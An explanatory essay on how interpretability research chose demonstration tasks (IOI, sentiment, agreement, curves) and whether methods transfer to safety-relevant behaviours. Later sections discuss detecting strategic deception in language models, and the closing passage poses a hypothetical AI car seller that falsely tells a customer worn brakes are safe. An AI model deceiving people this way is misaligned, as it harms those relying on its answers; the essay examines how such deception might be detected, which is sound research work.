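# Demonstration tasks in interpretability research and what they show about progress

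## What is a demonstration task, and why does its choice matter?

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Developers design a training process, and that process, rather than a person, sets the millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine what the network does. A developer can therefore train a network that translates French well and have little idea how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to work out the actual computation the network performs.

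No one can explain everything a large network does at once, so researchers typically test a method on a single behaviour, called the demonstration task. Well-known examples include judging whether a sentence is favourable, making a verb agree with its subject, adding numbers and copying the right name. The field's aims are much broader. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list among them monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, editing how the systems work, and predicting what they will do in untried situations. They also set a high bar for understanding a network's decision-making, which they define as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

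### Language models and their activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a passage as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. It then adds one of the high-scoring tokens to the passage and repeats the process.

Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from the passage to the scores. They change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed after training. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token in the passage has a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Attention heads move information from one token's list to another's, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform each token's list separately. Both add their output to the running list, so the final list is a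 sum of contributions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason why transformers suit mechanistic analysis, since a researcher can separate the sum into its parts.

### The basic tools

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one for sentiment, a researcher runs the model on film reviews, labels each review favourable or unfavourable, and fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the labels of unseen reviews. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, since it may have no effect on later layers. A flexible enough probe can also find patterns in noise, so one check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

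Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher replaces the activation with one from a different input and sees whether the output changes. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researcher runs the model on a second sentence in which Peter gives the drink, then copies one attention head's activation from that run into the run on the first sentence. If the preference for "Mary" drops sharply, the head was carrying information the answer depends on. Researchers usually measure this preference by the logit difference, here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

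The replacement activation has to be chosen with care. *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification* (2022), a companion post from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, describes an early mistake. The researchers replaced the activations of certain heads with their average across IOI sentences and saw little effect, even though those heads detect the repeated name. The average still indicated that a name was repeated, though not which one.

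A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributed indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from OpenAI, to 26 attention heads. To test a circuit, researchers disable it and check that the behaviour disappears, then disable everything else and check that the behaviour survives. A circuit that passes both tests is faithful, meaning it matches what the full model computes. Few circuits pass fully. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance.

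A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations in a form people can try to label. Single neurons are hard to label because they often respond to several unrelated things. The SAE turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds *h* from *z*. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in *z*, which pushes most entries to zero. The nonzero entries are the active features. If a feature is active almost only on passages about explosives, a researcher may label it "explosives" and monitor when it is active.

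A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They can make one for refusal by averaging the activations over requests the model refuses and subtracting the average over requests it answers. Adding this vector makes the model refuse more, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. This shows that the direction influences refusal, but it does not explain how the model decides to refuse.

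### What makes a task easy to interpret

In 2022, the post *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2 small* asked the public for more behaviours to study. The ideal task would appear in ordinary text and be easy to find with a search pattern. It would follow a simple heuristic, ideally one that fits in a Python function, and GPT-2 small had to be able to do it already. Acronyms fit these criteria well. Given "In a statement released by the Big Government Agency (", the model writes "BGA". The companion post on IOI adds that algorithmic tasks have inputs that are easy to generate and a well-defined right behaviour.

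Together, these requirements describe a task that is easy to interpret. A person can state a short rule for it, each input has a single answer that anyone can check, researchers can make inputs in bulk from a template, and the model does the task reliably.

Each property helps the tools work. The rule gives the researcher a hypothesis about what to look for inside the network. A single answer lets the researcher measure success with one number, such as the logit difference. A template supplies pairs of inputs that differ in exactly one respect, which patching requires. Reliable performance means there is a behavior to explain.

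| Task | Short rule | Single checkable answer | Inputs from a template | Model reliably does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in simple sentences |
| Addition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large models do, GPT-2 small does not |
| Sentiment | Only a rough one | Usually | Yes | Yes, in plain cases |
| Strategic deception | No | No | Only as invented scenarios | Uncertain |
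| Long-range planning | No | Rarely | In narrow cases, such as rhyme | Varies by model |

Subject-verb agreement is a nearly ideal demonstration task. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are" because it agrees with "keys" and not the nearer noun, "cabinet", and researchers can easily make many more examples by swapping the nouns.

Children learn a rule for addition, but a small model may not follow it. Haoxing Du, replying to suggestions for Redwood's list, remarked that GPT-2 small seemed to know the rough order of numbers yet "appears quite bad at actually knowing how numbers work". Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, chose an easier number task for the same model. It had to complete sentences about a war that lasted from one year to another, and any later year was a correct ending. Even when a network can do arithmetic, it may not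 use the rule a person would state. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock) using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers recognised only afterwards.

The weakest part of the sentiment task is its rule. Weighing the kind words against the harsh ones works for "The film was dreadful" but fails on sarcasm. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which tests ways of evaluating interpretability research, lists sarcasm among its open-ended questions, separate from standard tasks such as IOI and acronyms.

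Even IOI, the field's exemplary task, is imperfect. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the blogger ronakrm ran GPT-2 small on all of the roughly nine million sentences that one family of the original IOI templates allows. The model got a noticeable fraction of them wrong and failed on the name Lisa. The four properties are therefore matters of degree, though these tasks still differ greatly from those in the bottom two rows of the table.

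*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. This definition depends on what the model believes and intends, so the text alone isn't enough to tell whether it applies. For example, developers might train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. Its answers are false, but Smith and colleagues think it is probably executing a learned response and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. They compare such cases with a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden. Telling a learned response from a strategy requires varying what the model knows about its audience and checking whether its behaviour changes. Each label therefore takes a research project, whereas labelling an example of subject-verb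 agreement only requires looking at the verb.

Templates do not solve the problem either. Anyone can write a scenario that invites a lie, but the model may treat it as fiction. When Smith and colleagues cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, it wrote a scene with details such as ramrod posture and adrenaline. Researchers also cannot count on models to deceive unprompted. Developers train assistants to be honest, and in late 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that current models never deceived strategically in natural settings.

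*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives a testable definition of planning. Under this definition, a model is planning for a later word if some internal feature at an earlier position meets two conditions. First, the feature must encode the later word, meaning that translating the feature into vocabulary scores puts that word near the top. Second, subtracting the feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later word from the text. An IOI experiment can stop after one token, but a test for planning has to regenerate a stretch of text and follow the changes through it. Barez and colleagues note that most circuit-discovery methods explain the choice of one specific token and have trouble with behaviour that unfolds over many.

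We also learn less from a model's success at rhyming than from its success at addition, because a rhyming couplet may come from a plan or from a last word that happens to rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) requires evidence both that planning information is present and that the model uses it. It finds that in many models the information is present at the end of a line, but the text that follows depends on a different position.

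### From an easy task to a dangerous behaviour

The reasoning that connects the two halves of the table has three steps:

1. Researchers used a method to explain behaviour A.
2. Behaviour B matters for safety.
3. So the method will probably explain B.

People seldom state the argument this bluntly. The IOI paper made a similar but more cautious argument, that work on a real language model gives somewhat more confidence than work on a toy model that the lessons will carry over to larger models. For safety, the lessons must also carry over from tasks like copying names to something like deceit.

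Smith and colleagues discuss a version closer to the full inference under the heading "Just hope things generalize", in which researchers train a detector on simple deception and trust it to work on strategic deception. They accept that this might work, since steering vectors from a single pair of prompts work reasonably well, but nobody can check without confirmed examples of strategic deception. A company would want to know that a detector works before halting a deployment because of it.

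How strongly success on task A suggests that a method will work on task B depends on what the tasks have in common. If the method succeeded partly because A had matched inputs and a single right answer, its success is weaker evidence about B, which will lack them. The inference also depends on how researchers chose A. The IOI researchers called their own work "streetlight interpretability" because they looked where they expected to see something, and they warned that IOI was probably unrepresentative of how easy interpretability is in general. Even repeated success on tasks chosen this way is weak evidence about tasks that nobody would have chosen.

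The inference matters more here than it might in another field, because explaining A is often of little practical use in itself. *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* argues that where a behaviour is easy to elicit and detect, interpretability is unlikely to beat ordinary machine learning, which can train the fault away. Most behaviours with a checkable answer and a ready supply of inputs are easy to elicit and detect. So apart from scientific curiosity, the main reason to explain how a small model copies a name is that the explanation may help with behaviours that ordinary methods cannot handle.

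Disputes about whether success on a demonstration task, A, promises success on another task, B, tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the explanation of A matches what the model computes, which faithfulness tests on A can answer. The second is whether the same method works on B, which only trials on B, or on something convincingly like it, can show. The third is whether people were more confident than the results justified, which depends on what they said and what evidence they had at the time.

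Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. An account of IOI could be correct about every attention head and still be useless against deception. A probe could catch a dangerous behaviour even if nobody had explained the mechanism behind it. Whether confidence in a method was justified is also a separate question, because the method may turn out to work on B even if its supporters had spent years saying so without good grounds, and a careful forecast may turn out wrong. Barez and colleagues write that many studies assume mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, and they call that assumption "largely untested". This bears directly on transfer, but showing that anyone was overconfident would also require their dated claims and forecasts, including the hedges.

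## Which tasks did the field choose?

Researchers looked for grammar inside neural networks long before anyone called the work mechanistic interpretability. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman analysed how a small network's internal state changed as it processed a sentence word by word, and Barez and colleagues now count this as part of the field's history. The familiar tasks from later papers were mostly punctuation, grammatical agreement, sentiment, parse trees and curves in images, followed by short text-completion puzzles in transformers.

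### Quotes, brackets and line length

Before transformers, the usual language model was a recurrent network, which reads text one step at a time and carries a summary of it forward. The most common kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), keeps that summary in memory cells. Each cell holds one number *c*, and at every step the network computes a new value:

*c*(new) = *f* × *c*(old) + *i* × *g*

Here *g* is a candidate value based on the latest input. The gate *f* sets how much of the old value to keep, and the gate *i* sets how much of the candidate to add. Both lie between 0 and 1. A cell with *f* near 1 and *i* near 0 holds its value for a long time, so in principle it could store a fact such as whether the text is inside a quotation.

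In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) checked whether such cells exist in networks trained on real text. Their networks had between about 50,000 and 1.3 million parameters and learned to predict the next character of either *War and Peace* or the source code of the Linux operating system. The researchers called this setting an "interpretable testbed". When they coloured the text by a cell's value at each character, some cells were easy to interpret. One cell's value started high on each line and fell steadily until the line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or code comments. The quote cell kept track of quotations over about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100.

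The cells are consistent with what the networks predicted well. The LSTM did much better than a model that saw only the previous 20 characters at predicting closing brackets and line breaks, which depend on text further back. But Karpathy and colleagues did not switch off any cell to see whether these predictions got worse, so the link between the cells and the predictions is plausible but untested.

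Readable cells were also a small minority. The paper gives no figure, but Karpathy informally estimated about 5% for networks of this kind. Much of the networks' behaviour remained unexplained too. On *War and Peace*, the best LSTM gave the correct character a probability below 50% in 42% of cases. The largest group of these errors came just after a space, a quotation mark or a line break, usually where a new word begins. Predicting the next word requires some understanding of what the passage is about, which none of the cells shown tracked.

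*LSTMVis* (2016) first tested its visualisation tool on an even simpler task, an invented language of nested brackets, at most four deep, in which every digit had to equal the current depth. A network can't write the right digits without tracking depth, so the researchers knew in advance what the tool should find. This is a sensible way to check a tool, but it gives little idea of what the tool would find in ordinary text.

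### Sentiment, first as a unit and then as a direction

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews to find out whether predicting text one byte at a time would lead a network to represent a high-level concept. They chose reviews because these resembled the sentiment tests they planned to run.

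A threshold on the value of one unit alone correctly classified the sentiment of 92.30% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues inferred that this unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. Unlike Karpathy and colleagues, they also intervened on the network. When they held the unit at its positive or negative extreme during text generation, the network produced praise or complaints. They left open why the unit had formed, but suggested that sentiment might be very useful for predicting the rest of a review.

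The inference about "almost everything" was wrong. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained it. Accuracy on short film reviews went from 91.76% to 91.87%, and accuracy on the longer IMDB reviews fell by only half a point. The other 4,095 units together evidently held nearly all the same information. Classifiers built on 100 randomly chosen units also usually beat one built on the sentiment unit alone.

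Comparing a hundred units with one is uneven, and 88.5% on the short reviews is still remarkable for a single unit. Donnelly and Roegiest also removed the unit only from the classifier, not from the language model, so their result doesn't undermine the writing experiment. It shows that a unit can be readable, accurate and influential while most of the information is also present elsewhere. They found a second weakness in the network's final state, which Radford and colleagues had used to summarize a whole review. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of each short review cut the full classifier's accuracy to 52%, close to guessing.

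By 2023 the model under study was usually a transformer, and researchers looked for directions in activation space instead of single units. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) chose sentiment because it matters across many language tasks. They generated reviews from a template, filling in an adjective and a verb that were either both favourable or both hostile. They then computed a sentiment direction in five ways, which all gave similar results. The simplest was to take the difference between the average activations for favourable and hostile adjectives, the same way a steering vector is computed.

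Tigges and colleagues then patched activations along this direction only, leaving everything else alone. They did this in a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models, and counted how often the verdict reversed:

| Method of finding the direction | Template reviews reversed | Real review phrases reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to change the model's answer | 100% | 53.5% |
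| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Clustering, without labels | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

The direction clearly carries over from the template to real reviews, since a random one has almost no effect. But the direction has a much weaker effect on the reviews than on the template. The real phrases were also a favourable sample, because the researchers had dropped the 17% that the model misjudged.

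Another experiment, on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, gave stronger results. It used only reviews that the model classified correctly. Erasing the direction from every token at every layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would score 50%. Nearly half of this effect came from commas, because the model had gathered the sentiment of a clause at the comma that followed it. Although the task is easy, this result would have been hard to predict.

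Tigges and colleagues also traced a circuit of nine attention heads for the template task in GPT-2 small, but they hardly examined the MLPs. They doubted that they had found one universal sentiment direction and suspected that it would split into more specific kinds of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a related doubt, using pairs of texts that describe the same event but differ in sentiment and in how the language is used. On safety, Tigges and colleagues named detecting deception as the long-term goal of such work, but conceded that a single "deception direction" seemed "a bit naive to postulate".

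### Syntax, and what a probe can prove

Linzen and colleagues made subject-verb agreement a standard test for language models with *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016). They chose it because linguists commonly treat agreement as evidence that human language has a hierarchical structure. One of their networks made errors on only 17% of verbs even when four nouns of the opposite number stood between subject and verb. The task tested behaviour, and many later studies also looked only at outputs.

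In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, with 1,300 units in two layers. They disabled the units one at a time and tested the network on template sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy". Two units mattered far more than the rest. Without the first, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb fell from 92% to 48%. Without the second, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun before the verb fell from 87% to 54%.

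Lakretz and colleagues used the gates to explain how these units work. When the subject appears, the unit's input gate opens and the cell stores the subject's number. The input gate then mostly closes, which keeps nouns like "car" from overwriting the stored value, and the output gate releases the value just before the verb. This comes closer to explaining a mechanism than anything in the quote-cell paper, because it combines an intervention with an account of each step.

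Lakretz and colleagues explained only part of number agreement. In short sentences like "the boy greets the guy", disabling any single unit made little difference, because many other units also carried the number of the most recent noun. They left a full description of those units for later and set aside sentences with relative clauses. On test sentences drawn from real text, disabling the plural unit still hurt performance, but disabling the singular unit had no comparable effect. They took this as a reason to use carefully built sentences. That is reasonable for finding a mechanism, but the templates made the singular unit look more important than it is in everyday text.

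Most work on syntax in these years used probes. A common target was part of speech (noun, verb and so on), and the most ambitious was the parse tree, a diagram of which word depends on which. In "the boy near the car greets the guy", "boy" is one step from "greets" in the tree, although "car" is nearer in the sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole trees in ELMo and BERT, two widely used language models of the time. Each word *i* has an activation vector *h*ᵢ. The probe is a matrix *B*, fitted so that

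‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of steps between words *i* and *j* in the tree.

A second matrix does the same for each word's depth in the tree. Such matrices existed for ELMo and BERT but not for simpler baselines. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion post, uses pictures to show that after the transformation, joining each word to its nearest neighbour roughly reproduces the tree a linguist would draw.

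The meaning of such a result depends on how much the probe has learned by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "run" might always get tag 17. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. A small neural network used as a probe on ELMo scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes did about equally well on real parts of speech, but the neural network could have reached much of its score by memorising.

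*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes models trained on a task for which the information the probe looked for was useless. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe could still tell past from present about 80% of the time, nearly as often as with models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When the models started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy in ordinary training fell to between 60% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

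In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses a property by deleting it from the model's activations. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new probe could beat guessing. Then they checked how well BERT filled in hidden words. Deleting coarse parts of speech cut its accuracy from 57% to 33%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by about two points. Deleting information about where phrases begin lowered it by less than one point, even though a probe could read that information with 86% accuracy.

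BERT may still have used phrase boundaries at an earlier layer, since the deletion came at the end. The deletion method was also imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with newer ways of deleting a property. In one test, the original method's random deletions cut BERT's accuracy from 57% to 9%, a larger drop than deleting the property itself caused. With a newer method, random deletions barely reduced accuracy, while deleting the property lowered it to 45%. These results still support the conclusion that BERT uses some of this information, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the deletion method.

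Grammar made such checks possible, because researchers knew the right labels and could invent meaningless ones for comparison.

### Curves, and the pictures people saw

Researchers also studied image networks during the same period. Barez and colleagues trace this work to a 2014 study in which Zeiler and Fergus examined AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, and found that its early layers responded to edges and its deeper layers to more complex patterns. In 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues popularised feature visualisation, in which a computer adjusts an image step by step until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. The pictures were striking and many were easy to describe, but one neuron was harder to interpret because it appeared to respond to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars.

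The article led with selected pictures, so a reader who saw only those could not tell whether they represented most neurons or a few. OpenAI Microscope, a public library of such images, lets anyone look at the rest. A random sample from a deep layer of the network Inception-v4 is much harder to describe than the article's pictures, but the article used a different network, so the comparison does not measure how selective it was.

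There is also some doubt about how much the synthetic images help. In a 2020 experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people predicted a neuron's responses better from real photographs that strongly activated it than from synthetic images. Defenders of feature visualisation reply that it complements photographs. For example, two neurons may respond to the same photographs of dogs, and only the synthetic images show that one responds to the fur and the other to the snout.

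Starting in 2020, Olah and colleagues moved from studying single neurons to studying circuits. Their best-studied example was a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each detector responds to curves facing a particular way. Olah and colleagues found these neurons interesting because they lie between edge detectors, which most researchers already accepted, and detectors for things like faces, which many doubted. Earlier neurons detect edges, and a curve detector adds up evidence from edges whose angles change along the arc. Nick Cammarata and colleagues tested this family so thoroughly that little doubt remains about it.

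The mechanism found for curve detectors is the one most people would have guessed. A large network contains so many possible groups of neurons that a researcher free to choose among them will find some that look like sensible mechanisms. The tests on curve detectors rule out the worry that their mechanism only looks sensible, but they don't show how many of the network's other neurons could be explained the same way.

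### Short puzzles in transformers

When the mechanistic branch turned to language, its first major result was the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. If a story introduces "Ada Quill" and later mentions "Ada" again, two attention heads in different layers together predict "Quill". The earlier head records, at each position, which token came just before. The later head attends to the position preceded by "Ada", which contains "Quill", and raises the score of "Quill" as the next token.

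Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, a simple copying mechanism, in 2021 in small transformers made only of attention layers. In 2022 they argued that these heads might account for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a passage. That would make the mechanism important in models of every size. Their evidence was direct for small models but mostly correlational for large ones, and they rated some of it as weak.

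After IOI, researchers studied narrower tasks. One was greater-than, also in GPT-2 small. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak (2023) explained how a four-layer, attention-only transformer fills in the next argument name in a Python docstring, the note that describes what a function does. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied modular addition in a one-layer transformer trained only on that task.

The table leaves out docstrings but otherwise gives the main choices, with the reasons that the researchers offered at the time.

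| Task | Year | Model | Size | Stated reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes, line length | 2015 | Character-level LSTMs | Up to 1.3 million parameters | An "interpretable testbed" |
| Agreement | 2016, 2019 | LSTMs | 1,300 units in 2019 | Evidence of hierarchical structure in language |
| Sentiment unit | 2017 | LSTM variant | 4,096 units | Tests whether predicting bytes yields a high-level concept |
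| Parse trees | 2019 | ELMo, BERT | Up to 340 million parameters | Tests whether activations encode whole trees |
| Curves | 2020 | InceptionV1 | About 7 million parameters | Lies between accepted and disputed kinds of neuron |
| Induction | 2021–22 | Transformers | From two layers upwards | May explain in-context learning |
| IOI | 2022 | GPT-2 small | 117 million parameters | A simple algorithm in a real language model |
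| Greater-than | 2023 | GPT-2 small | 117 million parameters | A case of limited mathematical ability |
| Modular addition | 2023 | Transformer | One layer | Helps explain why some networks suddenly generalise |
| Sentiment direction | 2023 | GPT-2 small, Pythia | Up to 2.8 billion parameters | Matters across many language tasks |

Few of these reasons concern safety. Most are scientific, and several are good. A linguist, for example, has good reason to care about grammatical agreement whether or not it is easy to study. The small size of the models is harder to defend. GPT-2 small was already three years old when the IOI paper appeared, and OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a model about 1,500 times larger, in 2020. By mid-2024, researchers could study larger models with sparse autoencoders.

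### Real systems, familiar questions

The move towards ever smaller puzzles happened mainly in the mechanistic branch. Elsewhere, researchers often studied models that people used, such as BERT. Machine translation was also a popular choice. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) trained several translation models independently and looked for neurons whose activity matched across them, rather than starting with a chosen behaviour. It assumed that whatever all the models learn is probably important. Ravichander and colleagues worked with a benchmark of nearly 393,000 sentence pairs. Others mapped which words or pixels a prediction depended on, or debated whether attention patterns explain anything.

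Parts of the field did study real models, but the questions researchers asked varied less than the models they studied. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) reviewed the literature up to that point and found that researchers had mainly analysed word forms, meaning and syntax. The translation paper points to a practical cause. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so researchers could ask only about properties for which labels already existed. Linguists had spent decades producing such labels for parts of speech and parse trees.

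## Why did researchers pick these tasks?

Researchers who used probes tended to study grammar because labelled data already existed for it. Researchers looking for circuits could make labelled examples from a template, but only for behaviours simple enough to fit one. In 2022 Redwood Research was considering explaining many more behaviours of this kind, so it publicly asked for tasks that were common in ordinary text, solvable by a simple heuristic and within GPT-2 small's ability.

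Redwood applied these conditions loosely. A person could supply the labels if no program could, and the model only had to give the expected answer a high enough probability. Even IOI was not ideal, because it is hard to identify exactly which sentences in ordinary text involve the task.

Redwood thought induction and acronyms met the conditions best. Its other examples included subject-verb agreement, guessing an email address from a name and an employer, numbering the next citation in a text, and inferring someone's surname from a relative's. It was less keen on closing brackets and docstrings, which resemble the tasks Karpathy and colleagues had studied in 2015, and on tasks very similar to ones it already had. None of the conditions concerned how much a behaviour mattered, which is reasonable for a group trying to get better at explaining behaviours but makes the list a poor guide to which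 behaviours most need explaining.

### The IOI researchers' reasons

The IOI researchers explained their choice of task at length in the companion post to their paper. They picked IOI largely because it was crisp and algorithmic, and they admitted that their "streetlight interpretability" created "selection pressure for easy-to-interpret behaviors". Their post is a counterexample to the researcher Stephen Casper's complaint that interpretability papers gave no reason for choosing their tasks.

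The researchers had two technical reasons for wanting an algorithmic task. Such a task requires discrete steps, so the model is more likely to carry it out with distinct components that a researcher can find. It is also more likely to depend on a single circuit, whereas a looser behaviour may come from many weak associations spread across the network. The researchers suspected that most language model behaviour is of this looser kind. They also doubted that indirect object identification (IOI) was as tidy as they had hoped. The logit difference varied a good deal between sentences for reasons they could not explain, and they thought the model probably used slightly different circuits for different templates.

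Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested something close to this suspicion in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They made variants of IOI, such as sentences with three people instead of two, found a circuit for each variant, and checked whether it also worked on another. They compared 21 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits carried over without a measurable loss in only three pairs, one of the two did in 14, and neither did in four. So even a task chosen for its coherence seems to involve several overlapping mechanisms.

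The IOI researchers chose GPT-2 small over a toy model because they hoped to find evidence that mechanistic interpretability of large language models "wasn't doomed". An easy task suits that purpose, because if nobody could explain how a real language model copies a name, there would be little point in trying anything harder.

### What activation patching needs

The main tool of circuit research also favours tasks like IOI. Activation patching needs two prompts, and the experiment works best when they match closely. For IOI, a researcher might use this pair:

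- **Original:** "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: "Mary")
- **Altered:** "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: "John")

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which for this pair goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the altered prompt, where it should prefer "John".
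3. Run it on the altered prompt again, but overwrite one attention head's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the model's preference moves back towards "Mary".
5. Repeat for each of the other heads.

The usual measure compares the logit difference (LD) between "Mary" and "John" across the three runs:

effect = (LD patched − LD altered) / (LD original − LD altered)

Suppose the difference is +3 on the original prompt and −3 on the altered one, and patching a head brings it to −1.5. The effect is 1.5/6, or 0.25, so patching that head recovers a quarter of the preference. A researcher can also patch in the other direction, from the altered prompt into the original, to see which heads the preference for "Mary" depends on.

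The prompts should differ in one respect because activations carry a great deal of information at once. In this case they also reflect that the text is English, that it describes a trip to a shop and that a name is likely to come next. Both prompts share all of this, so patching picks out only what distinguishes them. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the choice of altered prompt changes what the experiment finds:

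| Names in the altered prompt | What patching then locates |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The name and position of the person receiving the drink |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Alice | What depends on one name appearing twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

Scrambling the names with random noise is easier than swapping words because it requires no second sentence. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on IOI and found that the methods identified different heads as important. They recommended swapping words because noise seemed to disrupt the model's normal workings.

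The two prompts also have to match in token length, word by word, so that the researcher can copy an activation from any position in one run to the same position in the other. The John and Mary prompts differ only at the tenth token, where changing the name swaps their roles. If one name took two tokens, every token after it would shift by one position. Zhang and Nanda therefore replaced words only with others of the same length in tokens.

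Automatic methods can avoid the problem by adding up each connection's importance over all positions, but then a connection that helps at one position and hurts at another may appear not to matter. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) found in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that such cancellation changed about 17% of the connections ranked in the top 1% for IOI, compared with about 4% from using different subsets of the data. They instead label stretches of text by role, so that "Black Plague" in one sentence can line up with "war" in another. This allows prompts of different lengths, although they must still have the same parts in the same order.

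The answer should be a single token because the experiment measures the model's scores at one point in the text. This limits which models can be tested, even on arithmetic. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran a subtraction task on only one of their three larger models because the other two split numbers into digits.

Comparing the scores of two particular answers cancels out other effects that the two answers share. For example, a component that makes every name more likely raises the scores of "Mary" and "John" without changing the difference between them. Unlike probabilities, the scores are also approximately the sum of contributions from different components. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's score might raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its initial probability.

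The two-way comparison also misses answers that nobody planned for, such as "her" or "the" after "gave a drink to". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) let models continue IOI sentences freely in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic methods. GPT-2 small produced the right name 92% of the time, and the far larger Llama 3.1 8B only 71%. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at working out who received the drink, and may have scored lower because it more often produced other continuations.

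### The same experiment on a misleading answer

Suppose an AI model is selling a used car. Its instructions mention that the brakes are worn, a customer asks whether the car is safe, and the model says yes. To find out how the model misleads the customer, a researcher needs a matching prompt in which it doesn't mislead them.

One option is to change "worn" to "new". The prompts then differ by one word and line up perfectly. But the model outputs "yes" for both, which is misleading in one case and honest in the other. The logit difference between "yes" and "no" may hardly change, so patching would have almost nothing to restore. Any difference in the activations could also reflect the condition of the brakes rather than deceit.

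Another option is to keep the worn brakes in both prompts and change an instruction from "answer honestly" to "answer deceptively". The answers then differ, but so do the instructions, so patching will find components that process the instruction and make the model follow it. If a model misled customers without being told to, its prompt would have no such word to swap.

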